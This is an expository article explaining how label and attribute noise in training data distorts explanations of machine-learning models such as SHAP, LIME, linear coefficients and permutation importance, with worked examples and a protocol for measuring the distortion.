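# How noise in training data distorts explanations of machine-learning models

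## Label noise, attribute noise and the two kinds of explanation

A supervised machine-learning model is a function that a computer fits to past records. Each record pairs input values, called attributes or features (a patient's age, an applicant's income), with a recorded answer, called the label (has hypertension, repaid the loan). Training adjusts the function until its predictions come close to the labels. Doctors, lenders, regulators and scientists often use an explanation of the model to learn which attributes drive its predictions, and in which direction. But records contain errors, and a training procedure has no general way to tell wrong entries from right ones, so it fits both. Patterns the model learned from the wrong entries can then appear in the explanation, where readers can mistake them for real findings.

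People in low-income areas have less access to health care, so their records may miss hypertension more often, as Jackson, Groth and Harmouch note in *Fault Lines* (2025), a benchmark of how models cope with wrong labels. In an invented example, a richer and a poorer district each have 1,000 patients, 300 of whom have hypertension. Doctors in the richer district diagnose every case, while those in the poorer district miss 40% of them, so the records show 300 cases in the richer district and 180 in the poorer one. A model that predicts hypertension from the district alone will learn a risk of 30% for the richer district and 18% for the poorer one. Its explanation will present living in the poorer district as lowering the risk by 12 percentage points. This describes the model correctly but is false about the patients, because hypertension is equally common in both districts.

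### Errors in the labels

Label noise means errors in the recorded answers, and its effect depends heavily on which answers are wrong. Under uniform label noise, every label flips with the same probability ρ, whatever the inputs are. A clerk who occasionally mistypes loan outcomes produces this kind of noise. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) adds the condition that ρ is below one half, because above that the recorded label would be wrong more often than right.

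Class-dependent label noise flips the labels of positive and negative cases at different rates. *Label Accuracy in Electronic Health Records* (Germaine, O'Higgins and colleagues, 2025) measured it at a Dublin maternity hospital by comparing the general records with a database that the diabetes team kept from laboratory-confirmed diagnoses. The general records lacked the label "gestational diabetes" for 564 of 3,952 confirmed cases (14.3%) and wrongly carried it for 771 of the 33,699 pregnancies without the condition (2.3%). About 3.5% of all the labels were wrong, but because the condition is uncommon, nearly one in five pregnancies labelled with gestational diabetes did not have it.

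With feature-dependent label noise, the flip probability is a function of the inputs, ρ(x). The noise in the hypertension example is feature-dependent, and it is also class-dependent because only true cases go missing. Jackson and colleagues call this combination biased noise and regard it as closer to real records than random flips. The noise in the Dublin data may also depend on features. About 30% of the recorded cases in 2020, when Covid disrupted screening, had no match in the team's database, compared with 11% in 2021.

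A label can also be wrong because somebody chose the wrong thing to record. Mullainathan (2021) describes an algorithm that enrolled patients in a health programme based on their predicted use of health care. Its predictions were accurate for both Black and white patients. But Black patients use less care than white patients at every level of health, so predicted use understated their need relative to that of white patients. Black patients made up 18% of those enrolled automatically; by his figures, they would have made up 47% without the bias. An explanation of such a model can correctly list what predicts use of care and still mislead anyone who reads it as a list of what makes people ill.

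Semenova and colleagues use "noise" more broadly, to include the unpredictability of events, such as whether a released prisoner will reoffend within two years. An unforeseeable outcome that is recorded correctly is not a label error in the sense used here.

### Errors in the attributes

The inputs can be wrong as well. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2017), in *Does Machine Learning Automate Moral Hazard and Error?*, single out health data, in which both the outcome and the inputs are measured imperfectly. Errors in recorded input values are called attribute noise. For numerical attributes, the literature on measurement distinguishes two forms that look alike but behave differently.

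Classical error scatters the recorded value around the true one (recorded = true + error) and is independent of the true value, as when a blood-pressure cuff reads slightly high one day and slightly low the next. Berkson error scatters the true value around the recorded one (true = recorded + error) and is independent of the recorded value. It arises when everyone in a group is given the same recorded value. *Shared Dosimetry Error in Epidemiological Dose-Response Analyses* gives the example of islands contaminated by a nuclear accident, where each inhabitant's recorded dose is the island's average and the true doses vary around it. Both kinds of error make real effects harder to detect, but classical error also shrinks a fitted slope towards zero (attenuation), while Berkson error leaves the slope of a linear model correct on average.

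A single column of data can contain both Berkson and classical error. Air-pollution studies often use the reading from one central monitor as the exposure of a whole community. *Impact of exposure measurement error in air pollution epidemiology* separates the resulting error into parts. Residents' exposures differ from the community average, which is a Berkson-type error, and the monitor's reading can differ from the true level in the air, which may be classical error.

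Errors in categorical attributes are misclassifications, such as when a smoker is recorded as a non-smoker. It matters whether these errors depend on the outcome. EFSA's *Scientific Committee guidance on appraising and integrating evidence from epidemiological studies* calls misclassification non-differential when it is equally likely among people with and without the disease, and differential otherwise. For example, the error is differential if patients who have just been diagnosed with lung cancer report their past smoking more fully than healthy people do.

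The errors discussed so far were present when the model was trained. Other researchers add noise to an input at prediction time, without changing the trained model, and check whether the explanation changes. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (Wang, Ragodos and colleagues, 2024) calls this property "stability", the requirement that similar inputs and outputs receive similar explanations. The hypertension model would easily pass such a test because its explanation is perfectly stable, but that explanation is wrong about the patients every time.

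### Where the errors come from and how common they are

Many errors are clerical. Staff mistype an entry or paste in an old one, and *Addressing label noise for electronic health records* (2024) also lists incomplete information, system faults and faulty diagnostic tests. Other errors arise because an event was never recorded, as when no doctor diagnoses a heart attack. In Discover's *how bias can creep into health care algorithms and data*, the health-policy researcher Ziad Obermeyer describes the general problem: "We almost never observe the thing that we really care about." Human annotators disagree about ambiguous items. Automatic labelling rules save annotators effort, but *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (2025) points out that they tend to fail on inputs they cover badly. This makes their errors feature-dependent. Labels written by language models are a newer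 source of error.

Semenova and colleagues cite reports of 8.0% to 38.5% label noise in real datasets. In the most thorough recent count, *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, Larson and Leach (2026) reviewed all 400,000 pages of the standard benchmark for sorting scanned documents into types. They found about 10.5% of the labels wrong, ranging from 1.5% for résumés to 31.3% for letters. Part of that figure depends on how they defined the categories, because the benchmark came without written criteria and they had to supply their own. The best reported model agrees with the benchmark's labels 98.8% of the time. If the test pages are as badly labelled as the rest, that model must be reproducing the wrong label on at least 9.3% of pages, which is nearly nine in ten of the mislabelled pages.

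Other figures vary with who did the labelling. *Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood* (2026) gives a noise rate of roughly 5% as typical of real-world datasets. *Adjudicator* (2025) reports a rate of about 15% in a set of more than 500,000 product titles, where the errors depend on the item. *LARP* (2025) reports that crowd workers' first answers were wrong for 17.23% of the pictures in a relabelled version of CIFAR-10, a well-known image collection. Jackson and colleagues cite estimates of up to 30% for large health datasets. These rates come from datasets that somebody checked, so they should not be read as an average over all data in use.

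### How the explanations work

Explanations come in two kinds. An intrinsic explanation is the readable structure of the model itself, such as its coefficients, tree splits or rules. In a concept bottleneck model, it is the human-named concepts through which every prediction passes. A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate calculation after training, for a model too complicated to read. Of the methods below, linear coefficients and decision trees are intrinsic and the rest are post-hoc. LIME, SHAP and the gradient methods produce feature attributions, which are scores for how much each feature contributed to one prediction.

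A linear model has the form f(x) = β_0 + β_1 x_1 + … + β_p x_p. The coefficient β_j is the change in the prediction when x_j rises by one unit and the other attributes stay fixed. If x is 1 for the poorer district and 0 for the richer one, the hypertension model is f(x) = 0.30 − 0.12x. Logistic regression, the usual choice for yes-or-no labels, models the log-odds in the same form, and its coefficient for these data is about −0.67.

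A decision tree sends each record through a series of questions (is the patient over 50? does she smoke?) until the record reaches a leaf, which holds the prediction. At each step of training, the algorithm picks the question that best separates records with different labels. The path a record takes explains its prediction, and the whole tree explains the model.

Permutation importance works on any model. The analyst shuffles the values of one attribute among the records, which breaks its connection with the other data, and measures how much the prediction error rises. A large rise means that the model relied on the attribute. Because the calculation needs labels, label noise can affect it twice, first through the trained model and again through the test data. In the hypertension example, shuffling the district raises the mean squared error by 0.0072 when the error is measured against the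 recorded labels, but by exactly zero when it is measured against the true labels. Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues (2024) conclude in *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* that importance methods give insight into the process behind the data only under certain conditions.

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), introduced by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) in *Why Should I Trust You?*, explains one prediction at a time. It makes many altered copies of the input, for instance by deleting words from a text, and runs the model f on each copy. It then fits a small linear model g to the results by minimising the weighted sum of (f(z) − g(z))² over the copies z, with the largest weights on the copies nearest the original. The coefficients of g are the explanation. If a model classes a patient as having flu, for example, the coefficients might show that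 sneezing and headache counted for the diagnosis and the absence of fatigue counted against it. Because the copies are random, two runs can give different explanations. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) measures this variation as a noise floor for LIME. The variation comes from the explainer, not from the training data.

SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, borrows the Shapley value from game theory, a rule for dividing a team's winnings among its players. Start from the model's average prediction and reveal the features of one record one by one, noting how much the expected prediction moves each time. The size of each move can depend on the order, so SHAP averages over all possible orders. The resulting scores, written φ_j, add up to the difference between the prediction and the average. For a linear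 model with independent features the calculation collapses to a simple formula:

φ_j = β_j(x_j − mean of x_j)

In the hypertension example, the mean of x is 0.5 and the average prediction is 0.24. A patient from the poorer district gets φ = −0.12 × (1 − 0.5) = −0.06, which lowers the prediction to 0.18. A patient from the richer district gets +0.06, which raises it to 0.30.

Gradient attributions suit neural networks, whose output changes smoothly with the input. The simplest version takes the derivative of the output with respect to each input value, which measures how much the prediction would change if that value changed slightly. Integrated Gradients, a widely used refinement, adds up these derivatives along a straight line from a reference input to the actual one, then multiplies each feature's total by the difference between its actual and reference values. For a linear model the derivative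 is β_j everywhere, so the score is β_j(x_j − reference value of x_j), which is the SHAP formula again when the reference is the mean.

Such agreement is rare on complicated models. The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison of six of these methods in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. The methods can disagree without any of them being mistaken, because they make different choices about what it means for a feature to be absent and what to compare the prediction with. According to the survey, no attribution makes sense without those choices.

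### From data to model to explanation

Training on data produces a model, and an explainer then produces an explanation of that model. *From Correlation to Causation* (2022) describes how anyone who uses the explanation to learn about the world has to reason in the opposite direction, from the explanation to the model, then to the dataset and finally to the population. Trustworthy explanations become harder to obtain with each step.

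Error can enter in two places. The model may learn the wrong function, or the explainer may misdescribe the function that the model learned. For a single coefficient the two contributions simply add:

β_reported − β_true = (β_model − β_true) + (β_reported − β_model)

Here β_true is the coefficient that error-free data would give, β_model is the one the model learned, and β_reported is the one in the explanation. In the hypertension example, β_true is 0 and β_model is −0.12, so an exact explainer reports −0.12. Suppose another explainer uses too few samples and reports −0.08. That value describes the model less accurately but happens to be closer to the truth about the patients, so switching to the exact explainer would make the conclusion about patients worse.

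Fidelity to the model is how accurately an explanation describes what the trained model computes. Fidelity to the world is how accurately it describes the relationship that error-free data would show. Even error-free data can show a correlation that isn't causal, so fidelity to the world doesn't establish causation. Intrinsic explanations have full fidelity to the model because the explanation is the model itself, but this doesn't protect them from errors in the training data.

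*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) makes a related distinction between two versions of SHAP. A rejected loan applicant wants to know what the bank's model did with her application, so she should get attributions that credit only the features in that model. A biologist looking for genes that affect a drug's action cares little about any particular model and does better with attributions that spread credit among correlated genes. In the paper's test, with 40 truly relevant genes among 1,000, the credit-spreading version recovered more of the 40. But "the data" in the title means the data as recorded, so if the records misstate the drug's effect, an explanation can be true to the data and still have poor fidelity to the world.

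Low fidelity to the world is sometimes easy to spot. Ribeiro and colleagues explained a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into Christianity and atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out data. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from message headers. The fault came from a quirk of the dataset rather than from wrong labels, and readers could easily see that headers have nothing to do with religion. The error in the hypertension explanation is harder to spot, because a reader who doesn't know about the missed diagnoses could easily invent a reason why people in the poorer district would be healthier.

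A test on held-out records will also not reveal the problem if those records have the same errors. Measured against the recorded labels, the distorted hypertension model has a mean squared error of 0.179, while a correct model, which predicts 30% for everyone, looks worse at 0.186. The correct model has the lower error only when measured against the true labels, at 0.210 compared with 0.217 for the distorted model.

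Many published studies assume, without checking, that an explanation of a model also describes the world. Wang and colleagues reviewed 181 papers that made substantive use of SHAP or LIME and found that about 42.5% treated the explanations as evidence about relationships in the data. Their simulations suggest that this would be risky even with error-free data. High accuracy was necessary for an explanation to match the true relationships but did not guarantee it, mainly because correlated features allow many equally accurate models (a Rashomon set) to rely on different attributes.

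## What a fidelity score measures and what it misses

Researchers who publish a post-hoc explanation often report a fidelity score with it, and readers may take a high score as a sign that the explanation is right. But the score measures only fidelity to the model. When the explanation is itself a small model g, as in LIME, its surrogate fidelity is how closely g reproduces the outputs of the black box f. A common version for numerical outputs is

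R² = 1 − Σ(f(z) − g(z))² / Σ(f(z) − f̄)²

The sums run over the inputs z on which f and g are compared, and f̄ is the mean of f over those inputs. For LIME, both sums use its distance weights. R² is 1 if g matches f exactly and 0 if g does no better than the constant f̄. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022) gives the general form, which adds up any chosen loss between the model's predictions and the explanation's.

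The formula does not include the true labels or the true attribute values. In the hypertension example, the model is f(x) = 0.30 − 0.12x, and an explanation that repeats this equation scores a perfect 1. The correct description of the patients, g(x) = 0.30 in both districts, scores 1 − 0.0072/0.0036 = −1.

Researchers often test SHAP scores by deletion because the scores do not form a predictive model. They replace the top-ranked features with uninformative values and measure how much the model's output changes. Fid+ and Fid− are similar measures. Fid+ records the change when the top features are removed, and Fid− records the change when only those features are kept. In *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification*, Balfaqih and Arief (2026) ran a deletion test on six models that predict whether medical supplies travel by air or by surface. Replacing SHAP's top five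 features with their training averages changed the predicted probability by 18.3 percentage points on average, compared with 4.7 for five random features.

The explanations described their models well by that test. But the models often had different top features, even though their accuracies were within four percentage points of each other. The mean Jaccard similarity of their top-five lists (the number of shared features divided by the number in either list) was 0.44, which corresponds to about three shared features out of five. Even if each list is right about its own model, the lists can't all correctly identify which features matter most in freight.

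### An explanation fitted to noise

Al-Shedivat, Dubey and Xing (2018), in *The Intriguing Properties of Model Explanations*, tested how fidelity changes when the features used in the explanation are full of errors. They represented each record in two forms. The neural network receives x, and the explanation uses z, which is easier to read. For handwritten digits, x was the full image and z was either a shrunken image or numbers describing the directions of edges. For film reviews, x was the text in order and z was either a bag of words, which ignores order, or a list of the review's topics.

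They then added several levels of Gaussian noise to z and left x clean. They trained an ordinary network on x alone and used LIME to explain it by fitting a linear function of the noisy z to the network's outputs. They compared this with a contextual explanation network, which uses x to choose an intercept b and weights w for each record, then predicts b + w·z using the noisy z. The weights serve as the explanation.

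LIME reproduced the ordinary network's decisions almost perfectly at every noise level. The longer paper, *Contextual Explanation Networks* (2017), describes LIME as doing so "essentially using pure noise". The contextual network's error rose as the noise increased. The researchers saw the same contrast when they removed features from z at random instead of adding noise. On clean digits, the two networks were about equally accurate, with an error rate of 0.76% for the contextual network using the shrunken image as z and 0.75% for the ordinary network.

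LIME's target is the output of a network that never receives z, so the noise cannot change the target. LIME also fits new weights around each input, which play no part in the prediction. With an intercept and hundreds of weights for each input, it can match the output whether or not z contains any information. In the extreme case, zero weights and an intercept equal to f(x) reproduce the output at that point exactly.

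In the contextual network, the noise enters the prediction through w·z, and training penalises the resulting errors against the labels. The network must also mix its weights from a small shared dictionary (64 sets of weights for the shrunken digits), which limits its ability to fit the noise in each record separately. LIME does better when the black box uses z. *Contextual Explanation Networks* proves that LIME recovers a contextual network's own weights if it samples closely enough around the input.

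A contextual network can produce a misleading explanation if its choice of weights already encodes the answer. The researchers looked for this in a model that predicts poverty in Uganda from satellite images and survey answers. The network mainly used two sets of weights, and most of the uncertainty about the answer remained after learning which set it had picked (conditional entropies of about 77% and 72%). The method also doesn't protect against label noise, because a network trained and tested on the same wrong labels can have low error.

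A fidelity score can also stay the same while the explanation changes. In November 2026, *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* reported an experiment on a random forest that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000. The experiment kept the forest fixed but rounded people's ages to the middle of a few bins before passing them to it. With three bins of equal width, LIME's attribution to age moved about three times as far as it did when LIME was rerun on unchanged data, yet its median local R² stayed between 0.543 and 0.545 in all conditions. SHAP's attribution to age moved 59 times as far as its own rerun variation, while its scores still added up exactly to the prediction, as they do by construction. With finer bins, LIME's movement was no larger than its rerun variation. The experiment changed the model's inputs rather than its training data, so it does not measure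 the effect of training noise.

### True to the model or true to the data

SHAP has to assign a prediction to a record when only some of its features are known. The interventional version fills in the unknown features with values from the dataset, ignoring any link with the known ones. The observational (or conditional) version uses values that usually occur with the known ones. If S is the set of known features, the interventional version computes E[f(x) | do(x_S)] and the observational version computes E[f(x) | x_S].

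Chen and colleagues illustrate the difference with the model f = x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃ and a record in which every feature equals 1. The features are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The interventional scores are 1, 2 and 3, however the features are correlated. If x₂ and x₃ have a correlation of 0.8 and x₁ is independent of both, revealing x₂ before x₃ raises the expected prediction by 2 + 3 × 0.8 = 4.4, because the expected value of x₃ rises to 0.8. Revealing x₂ after x₃ adds only 5 − (3 + 2 × 0.8) = 0.4. The observational score for x₂ is the average of these two increases, 2.4, and the same calculation for x₃ gives 2.6.

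Researchers disagree about which version to use. Sarpong and Commey report that Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommend the interventional version for almost all purposes because the observational one confuses association with causation. Aas, Jullum and Løland prefer the observational version for risk management because the interventional one tests the model on combinations of values that never occur.

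Chen and colleagues argue that the choice between interventional and observational SHAP should depend on the user's purpose, and they compared the two in practice. They trained a model of five-year mortality without body mass index. Interventional SHAP gave that feature no credit, while observational SHAP gave it some because it correlates with features in the model. In loan data, they replaced each applicant's highest-ranked features with average values. The predicted odds of default fell much further when the ranking came from interventional SHAP. In a gene-finding test, training a model that itself spreads weight over correlated genes worked about as well as using observational SHAP and took seconds instead of six hours.

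Their argument is convincing for correlated attributes, but neither version corrects for errors in the training data. Both average the outputs of the same f, and the observational version also takes its correlations from the recorded attributes. With only one attribute, as in the hypertension example, the two versions give the same score, which is a misleading −0.06 for a patient from the poorer district.

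An explanation can also be wrong about the world because the model is right for its job. Suppose a patient's true blood pressure x, measured in standard deviations from the average, determines a risk score y = 2x. A cuff records w = x + u, where the error u is independent of x and varies as much as x does. Only half of the variance in the readings is true signal (a reliability ratio of 0.5), so the best linear prediction of y from w has a slope of 0.5 × 2 = 1. The mean squared error of each slope depends on the readings the model will receive in use:

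| Slope | Cuff readings in use | Exact readings in use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (learned from cuff readings) | 2 | 1 |
| 2 (true relationship) | 4 | 0 |

A clinic that keeps using the same cuff should keep the slope of 1, because changing it to 2 would double the squared error. A SHAP score based on the slope of 1 also correctly explains the prediction for the patient. But a doctor who wants to know how risk changes with true blood pressure needs the slope of 2, and so does a clinic that buys an exact device.

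This defence of the shrunken slope assumes that the same errors will recur when the model is in use. It does not apply to wrong labels, because doctors want to predict hypertension rather than recorded diagnoses. The hypertension model's 18% risk estimate for the poorer district is therefore a bad prediction as well as a bad description.

### Measures that can detect distortion

To detect distortion, a measure has to compare the explanation with something other than the noisy model. In simulated data, the researcher sets the true coefficients and can compare the explanation with them. Rawal, Fu and colleagues list the usual measures in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (2025). One is feature agreement, the share of the true top n features that the explanation also ranks in its top n. Stricter versions also require the same sign, the same rank or both.

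If noise shrinks every coefficient by half, their ranking does not change, so all of these measures still show perfect agreement. Rawal and colleagues make a related point: for a model with two coefficients, the values (0.99, 0.01), (0.99, 0.98) and (0.02, 0.01) would all receive the same scores. A study of noise should therefore also report the signed error in each coefficient.

They also object that real data come without a true explanation, and that comparing every model with one fixed reference ignores differences between the models. These tests need simulations because of the first problem. The second matters for measuring fidelity to the model, but measuring fidelity to the world requires a reference that does not depend on what the model has learned. Their own measure, AXE, scores an explanation by how well its top features predict the model's output, so it cannot detect training noise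 either.

In one such simulation, *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data* (2025) trained decision trees on small logical problems with known answers. No explanation method matched the true importances on average across all datasets. LIME's scores were among the least affected by noise, but they gave too much importance to irrelevant attributes.

When the correct explanation is unknown but a clean version of the data exists, researchers can train the same algorithm on clean and noisy versions and compare the explanations, for example with Spearman's rank correlation. For K features, this is 1 − 6Σd²/(K(K² − 1)), where d is the change in each feature's rank. The correlation can stay high even when the top of the list changes. If the first two of ten features swap places, it is still 0.99, although the most important feature has changed. The overlap between the top-one lists falls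 to 0, while that between the top-two lists stays at 1. Reporting the correlation together with the overlap at several depths avoids relying on one arbitrary cut-off.

*Consistency of Feature Attribution in Deep Learning Architectures for Multi-Omics* (2025) used a similar measure, Kendall's tau, to compare SHAP rankings of biological molecules before and after the researchers added columns of pure noise. Kendall's tau is the share of feature pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. Agreement tended to fall, but how it fell depended on the sizes of the network's layers. Adding columns differs from introducing errors into existing attributes, but the result is a reason to keep the model's design fixed whenever clean and noisy data are compared.

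The label-permutation test, which Adebayo and colleagues introduced in 2018, uses the most extreme label noise. The researcher shuffles the training labels among the records, trains a second model of the same design and compares the two explanations. Shuffling destroys any real link between attributes and labels, so the explanation should change substantially. Subhash and colleagues report that heat maps from SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM, two gradient-based methods for images, did. Integrated Gradients and some other methods gave ambiguous maps that could mislead viewers. One suspected reason is that some methods multiply the gradient by the input, so outlines in the image appear whatever the model has learned.

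Passing this test shows only that an explanation depends on the labels. In the hypertension example, shuffling the recorded diagnoses among all 2,000 patients would usually give a fitted difference between the districts within 0.04 of zero. The actual coefficient of −0.12 is far outside that range, so the explanation passes, even though the difference comes entirely from missed diagnoses.

### How much explanations vary without any added noise

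Two models trained on the same data can receive different explanations because their random seeds differed. A seed fixes random choices such as a network's starting weights. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, found unstable SHAP rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets and proved that some instability is unavoidable when attributes are strongly correlated. If two attributes are near-duplicates, different seeds can produce equally accurate models that differ in which attribute they rely on more. A ranking that correctly describes each model must then change with the seed, so a fixed ranking must be wrong about one of the models unless it reports a tie.

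The amount of variation differs widely between studies. In data on elite football, *Interpretable Machine Learning for Football Performance Analysis* (2026) found mean rank correlations between seeds of 0.990 for a random forest and 0.909 for a neural network. Balfaqih and Arief compared SHAP rankings from 20 training runs of each freight model. Each run used a new seed and a new split of the data, so their figures include the effects of both. The top-five lists had mean Jaccard similarities between runs of 0.80 and 0.76 for the two tree-based models, but only 0.38 for a small neural network. Over all 47 features, however, a linear model had the most stable ranking (0.917, compared with 0.76 to 0.79 for the tree-based models), because the tree-based models' many unimportant features often changed places.

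The explainer also adds variation. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, describe a rejected loan application for which two SHAP runs on the same model shared none of their top three features. They varied the training seed and the explainer's seed separately, using 100 background records to fill in unknown features. Retraining generally caused more disagreement on two small datasets (392 and 988 records), while the explainer caused more on two datasets of about 45,000 records. A study that varies only one seed can therefore seriously underestimate the background variation.

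Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, run an explainer 50 times on the same model and find how far down the ranking the features remain clearly separated. In simulated data, this depth shrank as they packed more features into the same range of importance. On two of their four real datasets, SHAP's scores hardly varied and received the highest possible separation. The measure helps readers decide how much of a ranking to read, but like other stability tests, it cannot reveal training noise.

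### A noise-injection protocol

The following procedure combines these measures and separates the effect of training noise from the variation that seeds cause on their own.

1. Choose a reference dataset. Simulated data have known coefficients. A real dataset with carefully checked records is more realistic, but any errors the checkers missed will be in both the clean and the noisy versions, so the experiment measures only the effect of the added noise.
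2. Write down how the errors arise and how common they are. For example, flip every label with probability 0.1, delete 40% of the positive labels in one district, or add independent errors of a given variance to one attribute. Leave the test records clean.
3. Train M models on the clean data and M models at each noise level. Use the same design, settings and training records throughout, with a new training seed for each model and newly drawn errors for each noisy one.
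4. Explain every model on the same test records, with a new explainer seed each time. If the noise is in an attribute and will also be present in use, repeat this step with noisy test values.
5. Calculate three average squared distances between explanations: B for pairs of one clean-trained and one noisy-trained model, C for pairs of clean-trained models, and N for pairs of noisy-trained models. Then subtract the variation within each group:

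   distortion² = B − (C + N)/2

6. Train another set of models on permuted labels and calculate their distortion in the same way. This gives a scale for the other results, because it shows how far the explanation moves when the labels contain no information.
7. Report the distortion alongside the signed error in each coefficient, the top-k overlap and the fidelity score. A high fidelity score next to a large distortion means that the explainer is accurately describing a model that the noise has changed.

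The subtraction in step 5 works because the variances of independent random quantities add. Suppose a coefficient averages 2.0 over the clean-trained models, with a variance of 0.04, and 1.6 over the noisy-trained models, with a variance of 0.09. Then B is 0.4² + 0.04 + 0.09 = 0.29, C is 2 × 0.04 = 0.08 and N is 2 × 0.09 = 0.18. Subtracting the average of C and N from B gives 0.29 − 0.13 = 0.16, and the square root of that is the true shift, 0.4. Without the subtraction, the shift would appear to be 0.54. Subtracting only C would give 0.46, because the noise has also made the explanations more variable. The same formula works for one minus Spearman's correlation, which is proportional to the squared distance between two lists of ranks. In a small experiment, chance can make the result slightly negative, which means the seeds alone could explain the difference.

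The seeds must differ in all three kinds of pair. The age-binning experiment used the same random LIME samples when it compared binned with unbinned ages, but different samples when it measured the variation between reruns. Some of its effects were therefore smaller than the variation between reruns, but as its author notes, this doesn't mean that they were absent.

Error bars should come from resampling whole runs, because 20 models form 190 pairs but give only 20 independent results. Caraker and colleagues give a formula for the number of models needed to rank two features reliably by their average scores: M = 2.71σ²/Δ², rounded up. Δ is the average difference between the two features' scores, and σ is the standard deviation of that difference across seeds. If σ is three times Δ, each noise level needs 25 models.

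## How errors in attributes change coefficients and importance scores

A model trained on a badly measured attribute usually gives it too little weight and may shift the lost weight to other attributes. For linear models, simple algebra gives the size of both effects and shows that neither shrinks as the number of records grows.

### Attenuation with one attribute

Let X be the true value of an attribute and Y = βX + ε be the target, where ε covers everything else that affects Y. The records contain W = X + U instead of X. The error U is classical if it averages zero and is independent of X and ε. Estimates of the diversity of a person's gut bacteria have errors of roughly this kind. McCoy, Wooten and Peterson (2026) explain in *Tree-Based Predictive Models for Noisy Input Data* that a stool sample holds only a tiny part of the bacterial population, and that even two halves of one sample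 give different estimates.

A least-squares fit of Y on W has the slope cov(W, Y)/var(W). The error has no connection with Y, so the covariance is still β·var(X). But the error does add to the variance of the recorded values, which becomes var(X) + var(U). With enough data, the slope therefore approaches

λβ, where λ = var(X) / (var(X) + var(U))

The factor λ is called the reliability ratio, and the shrinkage is called attenuation or regression dilution. On a scatter plot, the errors spread the points sideways without changing their heights, which makes the best-fitting line flatter. In the earlier example, λ was 0.5, so the cuff readings gave a slope of 1 instead of 2.

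Fairly small errors can matter if the true values also vary little. Ting (2025), in *Why Machine Learning Models Systematically Underestimate Extreme Values*, considers models that infer a star's properties from its spectrum. The brightness at one wavelength typically varies between stars by at most 10% of its average. Measurement errors of 1% then give a reliability ratio of 0.99, errors of about 3% give 0.9, and errors of 10%, which are common for distant stars, give 0.5.

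Collecting more records does not reduce this bias, because λ depends only on the two variances. In the cuff example, a 95% confidence interval for the slope would run from about 0.8 to 1.2 with 100 patients and from 0.98 to 1.02 with 10,000. The larger sample narrows the interval around the wrong value, and both intervals exclude the true slope of 2. Ting confirmed the effect in simulations with 10,000 records, error-free labels and evenly spread true values, so neither faulty labels nor a shortage of extreme cases could have caused it.

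Collecting more measurements of the same quantity helps. Suppose each record contains p readings of X, each with an independent error whose variance equals that of X. Least squares gives every reading the coefficient β/(p + 1), for a total of pβ/(p + 1). This total is half of β with one reading and 91% of β with ten. However, each of the ten has a coefficient of only 0.09β, so an explanation that lists them separately will make them all look unimportant. Stellar spectra contain many such overlapping measurements, but Ting still found errors of around one per cent in simulated high-resolution spectra with low noise.

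Ting describes attenuation as a bias in predictions, with high values predicted too low and low values too high. This is consistent with the earlier finding that the shrunken slope predicts best, because the two statements are about different groups of patients. The predictions are right on average among patients with the same cuff reading, but too close to the population mean among patients with the same true blood pressure.

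Independent errors in a numerical target have a milder effect. They leave the slope correct on average and only make the estimate less precise, as McCoy et al. and Ting both point out.

Researchers can estimate λ by measuring the same people twice. If the two errors are independent of each other and equally variable, the covariance between the readings is var(X), so their correlation equals λ. *Exploring regression dilution bias using repeat measurements of 2858 variables* applies this idea to the UK Biobank, a large British health study. The median gap between a measurement at the first assessment and its repeat was 53 months. Some people's true values will have changed in that time, which makes the attributes look less reliable than they were when first measured.

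### Berkson error and misclassified attributes

With Berkson error, X = W + U instead, and U is independent of W, so the covariance of W and Y is β·var(W). Dividing by var(W) gives a slope of β, with no attenuation.

This result is useful when an analyst has to fill in missing values. *Measurement error in time-series analysis* describes a radon study that used an area's average for people without a reading of their own. This substitution leaves the slope of a simple regression unbiased if the averages are exact and exposures vary equally within every area. *Berkson Error* (2026) shows that a regression model's predictions can be substituted in the same way. Suppose a proxy Z equals X plus an independent error with the same variance as X. If X and Z are both centred on zero, the best linear prediction of X from Z is 0.5Z, and the prediction error is uncorrelated with that prediction. Using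 Z as the attribute halves the slope, while using 0.5Z gives the correct slope. Regression calibration, a standard correction for classical error, uses this fact.

An importance score can be wrong even when the coefficient is correct, because the score also depends on the spread of the recorded values, W. For a least-squares model, shuffling an attribute with coefficient b raises the mean squared error by 2b²·var(W). The average size of a SHAP score is proportional to |b| times the standard deviation of W. Classical error makes the recorded values more variable than the true ones, and Berkson error makes them less variable. The table gives each measure as a multiple of its error-free value, for normally distributed data.

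| Error in the attribute | Coefficient | Mean absolute SHAP score | Permutation importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical, with half the recorded variance due to error | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| Berkson, with half the true variance missing from the records | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.50 |

In a linear model, classical and Berkson error therefore push an attribute down an importance ranking by the same amount, even though only classical error changes its coefficient. In other models, Berkson error can bias the coefficients too. *Bayesian analysis of measurement error models using INLA* (2013) notes that logistic regression estimates are only approximately correct under Berkson error, even with unlimited data.

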